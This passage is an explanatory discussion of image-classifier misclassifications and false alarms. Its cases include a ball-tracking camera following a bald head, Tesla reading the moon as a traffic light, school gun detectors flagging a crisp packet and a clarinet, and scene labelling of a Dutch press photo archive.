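The extra label is easier to add in models trained on images and text. A user of CLIP could add "a radio telescope" to the written list of descriptions and have the program give no answer whenever that description matched best. The user would still have to think of radio telescopes beforehand, and the program could still match a telescope to the description of a similar-looking object.

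Average scores may also hide the most troublesome labels. *GHOST*, a study that models the features of each class separately, found that detection performance can vary widely between classes. For the scene classifier, a useful first step would be to calculate the false positive rate for just the photographs it labels "bank vault". If most of the radio dishes passed a threshold that kept 95% of the real vaults, "bank vault" would need a stricter threshold or a different score.

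## Reports from deployed systems

Mistakes by deployed classifiers usually come to light only when they cause trouble. The most widely reported cases involve detectors, which are systems that search video for particular objects, such as a ball, a traffic light or a gun. Unlike the scene classifier, which must choose a label for every picture, a detector can return nothing. It reports a gun that isn't there when some part of the picture scores above its threshold for guns.

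### A bald head and a yellow moon

In October 2020, the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed its home match against Ayr United to paying fans, who were kept out of the ground by Covid rules. The club used an automatic Pixellot camera with no operator. The camera was supposed to follow the ball, but it kept turning to a linesman's bald head, according to STV News' *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* (2020). Viewers missed some of the action, including the build-up to Ayr's goal, according to The Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*.

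In The Verge's *AI camera operator repeatedly confuses bald head for soccer ball* (2020), Pixellot blamed the error partly on the visual similarity between the linesman's head and the ball. It also said that the camera angle made the head seem to be inside the pitch and that the ball that day was yellow. The Courier also mentioned the autumn sun reflecting off the head. "Visual similarity" could therefore mean a round outline, a bright smooth surface, a similar colour or some combination of these.

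Pixellot's figures suggest that a round head alone wasn't enough to cause the tracking error. Its spokesperson told The Verge that the company had covered about 50,000 games the previous month, and that one of them had a tracking problem. Many of those games must have had a bald player, official or spectator in view. If any bald head could cause the error, there should have been far more complaints.

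The figure of one game in 50,000 counts affected games, so it doesn't give the ball tracker's error rate. The camera made the same mistake repeatedly in this game. The figure may also leave out some games. Pixellot responded publicly to this error after viewers complained on social media, but the company might never hear about a brief error at a match with a few dozen viewers. Pixellot said it fixed the problem shortly after the game.

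In July 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video of his car's display repeatedly showing the moon as a yellow traffic light while he drove on a highway. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) described the moon in the video as low and unusually yellow, and another owner replied with a similar clip. The driver later wrote that he could feel the car hesitate but it didn't slow down drastically, according to Automology's *Tesla's Autopilot Thought the Moon was a Yellow Traffic Light*. The feature was a Level 2 driver-assistance system, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light*. Level 2 requires the driver to keep watching the road, so he was the only person checking the output.

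None of these reports includes an explanation from Tesla. The moon and a yellow traffic light both look like glowing yellow discs above the road, so the system could have responded to the glow, the colour, the shape, the position or some combination of them. Business Insider also mentioned owners whose cars mistook the sun for a red light. That would fit a system that detects a light by its round glow and then uses colour to decide which light it is, but a video of the car's display can't confirm this.

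Other owners' videos show different kinds of mistake. One car slowed down on a 40-mph road because the system mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign, which Tesla fixed in a later update. Another car stopped repeatedly at a billboard showing a picture of a stop sign, and a third reacted to a truck carrying traffic lights. Better shape recognition would not fix the last two errors, because the system correctly recognized the shape of a stop sign and real traffic lights but failed to work out that they had nothing to do with the road ahead.

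### Two gun alerts in schools

On a Monday evening in October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The county's schools use a gun detector from Omnilert, which searches images from 7,000 cameras. The Baltimore Banner published the school system's timeline of what followed. The detector sent an alert at 7:04 pm, and by 7:06 safety staff had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and found only the crisp packet. Allen told the Banner that they pointed their guns at him and handcuffed him.

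In Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, a school system spokesperson acknowledged that the principal didn't know at first that the staff had cancelled the alert. The human check worked, but its result didn't reach the person who needed it. A detector that refers doubtful pictures to a person, one of the options in the previous section, depends on that person's decision being passed on as much as on its threshold.

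An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way Allen was holding it. Only his grip has much to do with shape, since a hand can hide part of a packet and change its visible outline. The company declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy. Allen said police showed it to him, and he thought it looked like a bag of chips. The staff reached the same conclusion within two minutes, so the packet probably didn't look much like a gun to people.

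Two months later, on 9 December, a detector from the company ZeroEyes mistook a student's clarinet for a rifle in a corridor at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes employees review flagged images before the company alerts anyone, and they approved this one. The school went into lockdown and an officer searched the classrooms. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the supposed rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student in the band room with the clarinet.

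A clarinet is a long dark tube, but its shape may not be the only reason the detector mistook it for a weapon. According to the police report, which the broadcaster obtained for News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown* (2025), the student was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest. He had come as a military character from a Christmas film for a dress-up day, and was holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. The school's letter to parents left out the costume and said only that a student was "holding a musical instrument as if it were a weapon", which made shape seem a sufficient explanation. The instrument, the posture and the costume could each have raised the detector's score, and they certainly could have influenced the people who reviewed the image.

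ZeroEyes' co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post that the company didn't think it had made an error, because the student strongly resembled someone about to shoot. If trained reviewers also saw a rifle, the picture may have been ambiguous, and the case would be little evidence of how networks differ from people. But the reviewers knew that the software had flagged a gun. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has studied school security systems, argued that a person in that position, with seconds to decide, will lean towards calling the object a weapon. Researchers could test whether the flag influenced the reviewers by mixing the image with ordinary corridor pictures and showing them to reviewers who don't know which ones the software flagged.

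Both school systems said the technology had worked as intended. Alaimo said school officials want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt", which means setting a low threshold. A low threshold misses fewer guns but produces more false alarms, and each false alarm can send armed police into a school. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network also warned of "alarm fatigue", where staff stop taking alerts seriously. Detectors can also miss guns. In January 2025, a detector at a Nashville high school failed to spot a student's gun because he was too far from the cameras, and he went on to kill a classmate.

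### Why the number of incidents is not an error rate

News reports can't show how often detectors make such mistakes, because most mistakes never become news. If the principal at Kenwood had known that the alert had been cancelled, probably nobody outside the school system would have heard about the crisp packet. The errors that do get reported also tend to be funny or frightening. If a detector mistook an umbrella for a rifle and a reviewer cancelled the alert a minute later, journalists would have little reason to report it.

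ZeroEyes told the Post that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but the report doesn't include the number of false alarms over the same period, so the detector could be very good or very poor. With 1,000 real detections, the share of false alerts would be 17% if there were 200 false alarms and 95% if there were 20,000.

Even a detector that is almost always right can be expected to raise an occasional absurd alert, because it processes so many images. To use an invented speed and error rate, suppose each of Baltimore County's 7,000 cameras supplies one image per second for ten hours a day, or 252 million images a day in total. If the detector wrongly flagged only one image in 100 million, staff would still get two or three false alarms daily. In practice the errors would come in clusters, since a detector that misclassifies an object in one image will probably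 misclassify it in the next, as happened with the linesman's head.

A useful account of false alarms would give the number of alerts per camera per day, the share that reviewers cancelled, and the share of the remaining alerts that were wrong. Omnilert and ZeroEyes must record much of this to run their services, but the coverage of the two incidents includes none of it. Pixellot's one game in 50,000 is the only figure in any of these cases that compares errors with total use.

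The causes are just as hard to establish without access to the detector. The companies could investigate by editing the images that triggered the alerts. In the clarinet case, they could replace the camouflage with a plain shirt, lower the student's arms, or put a folded umbrella in his hands, and run the detector again each time. If the alert remained with the umbrella but disappeared with the plain shirt, the clothing would matter more than the instrument. Until someone runs these tests, the operators' explanations are the best available, although companies have an interest in blaming unusual lighting rather than their software.

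### Tags that nobody checks

Most image classifiers do less dramatic work, such as the social media tagging that Recalcati and colleagues had in mind. Researchers in the social sciences, digital humanities and marketing may well use a ready-made model for this rather than train their own. A wrong tag then triggers no alert, and it stays in a count or a set of search results unless someone looks at the picture.

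The harm from this confusion depends on how common each class is. Suppose an invented collection of 10,000 holiday photographs has 500 of lighthouses and towers and ten of bank vaults. A classifier labels eight of the vaults correctly and mistakes 4% of the lighthouses and towers, or 20 photographs, for vaults. The count of lighthouses and towers is only slightly too low. But 20 of the 28 "bank vault" tags are wrong, so a researcher who used them to find photographs of vaults would mostly get lighthouses and towers.

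### A Dutch press archive

*Scene Detection in De Boer Historical Photo Collection* (Wevers, 2021) describes a project that used the same kind of network as the bank-vault study, a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. The archive holds about two million negatives from a press agency near Amsterdam, taken between 1945 and 2004, and its staff wanted people to be able to search them by scene.

The ready-made labels were a poor fit. Wevers, Vriend and de Bruin, who described the project again in *What to do with 2.000.000 Historical Press Photos?* (2022), found them too modern and too North American, with categories such as rodeo. Most of the photographs were also black and white. Wevers therefore used transfer learning, which means starting from a trained network's weights, giving it a new list of labels and training it further on new examples. With archivists and historians, he sorted 2,545 photographs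 into 115 categories, including "soccer", "parade" and "Saint Niclaus". (The paper's abstract gives the number of categories as 132.)

Wevers kept back a fifth of the photographs for testing. He compared 20 versions of the network, which labelled between 60% and 68% of these photographs correctly. The best version had the right label among its top five guesses for 89%. Choosing the highest of 20 scores on a test set of about 500 pictures tends to overstate accuracy a little, so the true figure may be slightly lower than 68%. The 68% also can't be compared directly with the 55% that the original network achieved on Places365, because the photographs and categories are different.

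The table shows the categories that the network confused most often.

| Correct category | Common wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Ceremony | Handshake |
| Handshake | Ceremony |
| Portrait of children | Group portrait |
| Group portrait | Ceremony |
| Residential neighbourhood | Street |
| Harbour | Boats |

Wevers considered these answers sensible because most of the pairs are closely related, but they also look alike. People shake hands at ceremonies, and the project's guidelines separate "harbour" from "boats" only by whether the picture focuses on the ships or their surroundings. As in the ImageNet audits, similar appearance or related meaning could explain such errors equally well.

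Some of these confusions may not be errors. The network labelled a photograph of people in uniform shaking hands as "handshake", but the correct label was "military". This was among the answers that the scoring penalised most heavily. Wevers concluded that the archive should allow several labels per photograph. He had already merged some categories that were hard to tell apart, such as bookshops and libraries, so the network could not confuse them. The list of common confusions therefore partly reflects his choice of categories.

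The most worrying mistakes involved funerals with lots of flowers, which the network sometimes labelled "parade". The confusion is understandable, because both events can involve flowers and crowds, but Wevers pointed out that it matters more than mistaking a car for a truck. He wanted to find a way to penalise such mistakes during training. A penalty based on a class hierarchy might not help, because a funeral procession and a parade could be close together in it. The penalty would have to reflect how much a label might upset a grieving family searching the archive.

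The network was poor at recognising funerals in general. Only a quarter of the photographs it labelled "funeral" showed one (a precision of 0.25), and it found only a tenth of the real funerals (a recall of 0.1). Wevers blamed the small number of training pictures, only ten, and their variety. In the later paper, Wevers and colleagues reported that errors were most common in categories whose photographs varied a lot, or where a photograph fitted several categories.

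Neither paper mentions a confusion like the one between lighthouses and bank vaults. The project couldn't have reproduced it because the new list of labels includes "tower" but not "bank vault" or "lighthouse". Removing a label stops a network from returning it, but doesn't remove whatever feature towers and vault doors had in common, which could now raise the score of some other label.

For a photograph of a couple at their wedding dinner, the network gave "dining room" a probability of almost 0.9. Its other top-five guesses included "group portrait", "marriage", "ceremony" and an unrelated label, "fishery". This error does little harm if the archive uses only the top label, but a search tool that matched any of the top five labels would return the wedding photograph in a search for "fishery".

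Wevers and colleagues asked volunteers on a crowdsourcing site to check the network's labels and report missing ones, a safeguard that large social media studies often lack. The team planned to add the checked photographs to the training data, so the corrections would improve later versions of the network as well as the catalogue.

### A real bank vault among the museum tags

Harvard Art Museums publishes machine-made tags for photographs in its collection, alongside information written by its staff. In October 2023, software from the image-recognition company Clarifai gave Jack Gould's 1948 photograph *Untitled (man inside round bank vault)* 20 tags, each with a score out of 100. Several are reasonable, including "building" (94.4), "door" (89.2) and "steel" (85.7). The unreasonable ones include "grinder" (91.6) and "no person" (93.6), although the photograph shows a man.

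Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't share a fixed total, so a high score for "machine" doesn't have to lower the score for "door". A tagger like this can describe several aspects of a picture at once without having to choose between "military" and "handshake", but each label can still be wrong despite a high score.

None of the 20 Clarifai tags is "vault", so a visitor who searched only those tags for that word would not find the photograph, while a search of the titles would. The vault's round metal shape may explain the tag "grinder", which would be the reverse of the error that labelled towers and telescopes as vaults. But this is one photograph, chosen because it shows a bank vault, and nobody has altered it to see which tags change.
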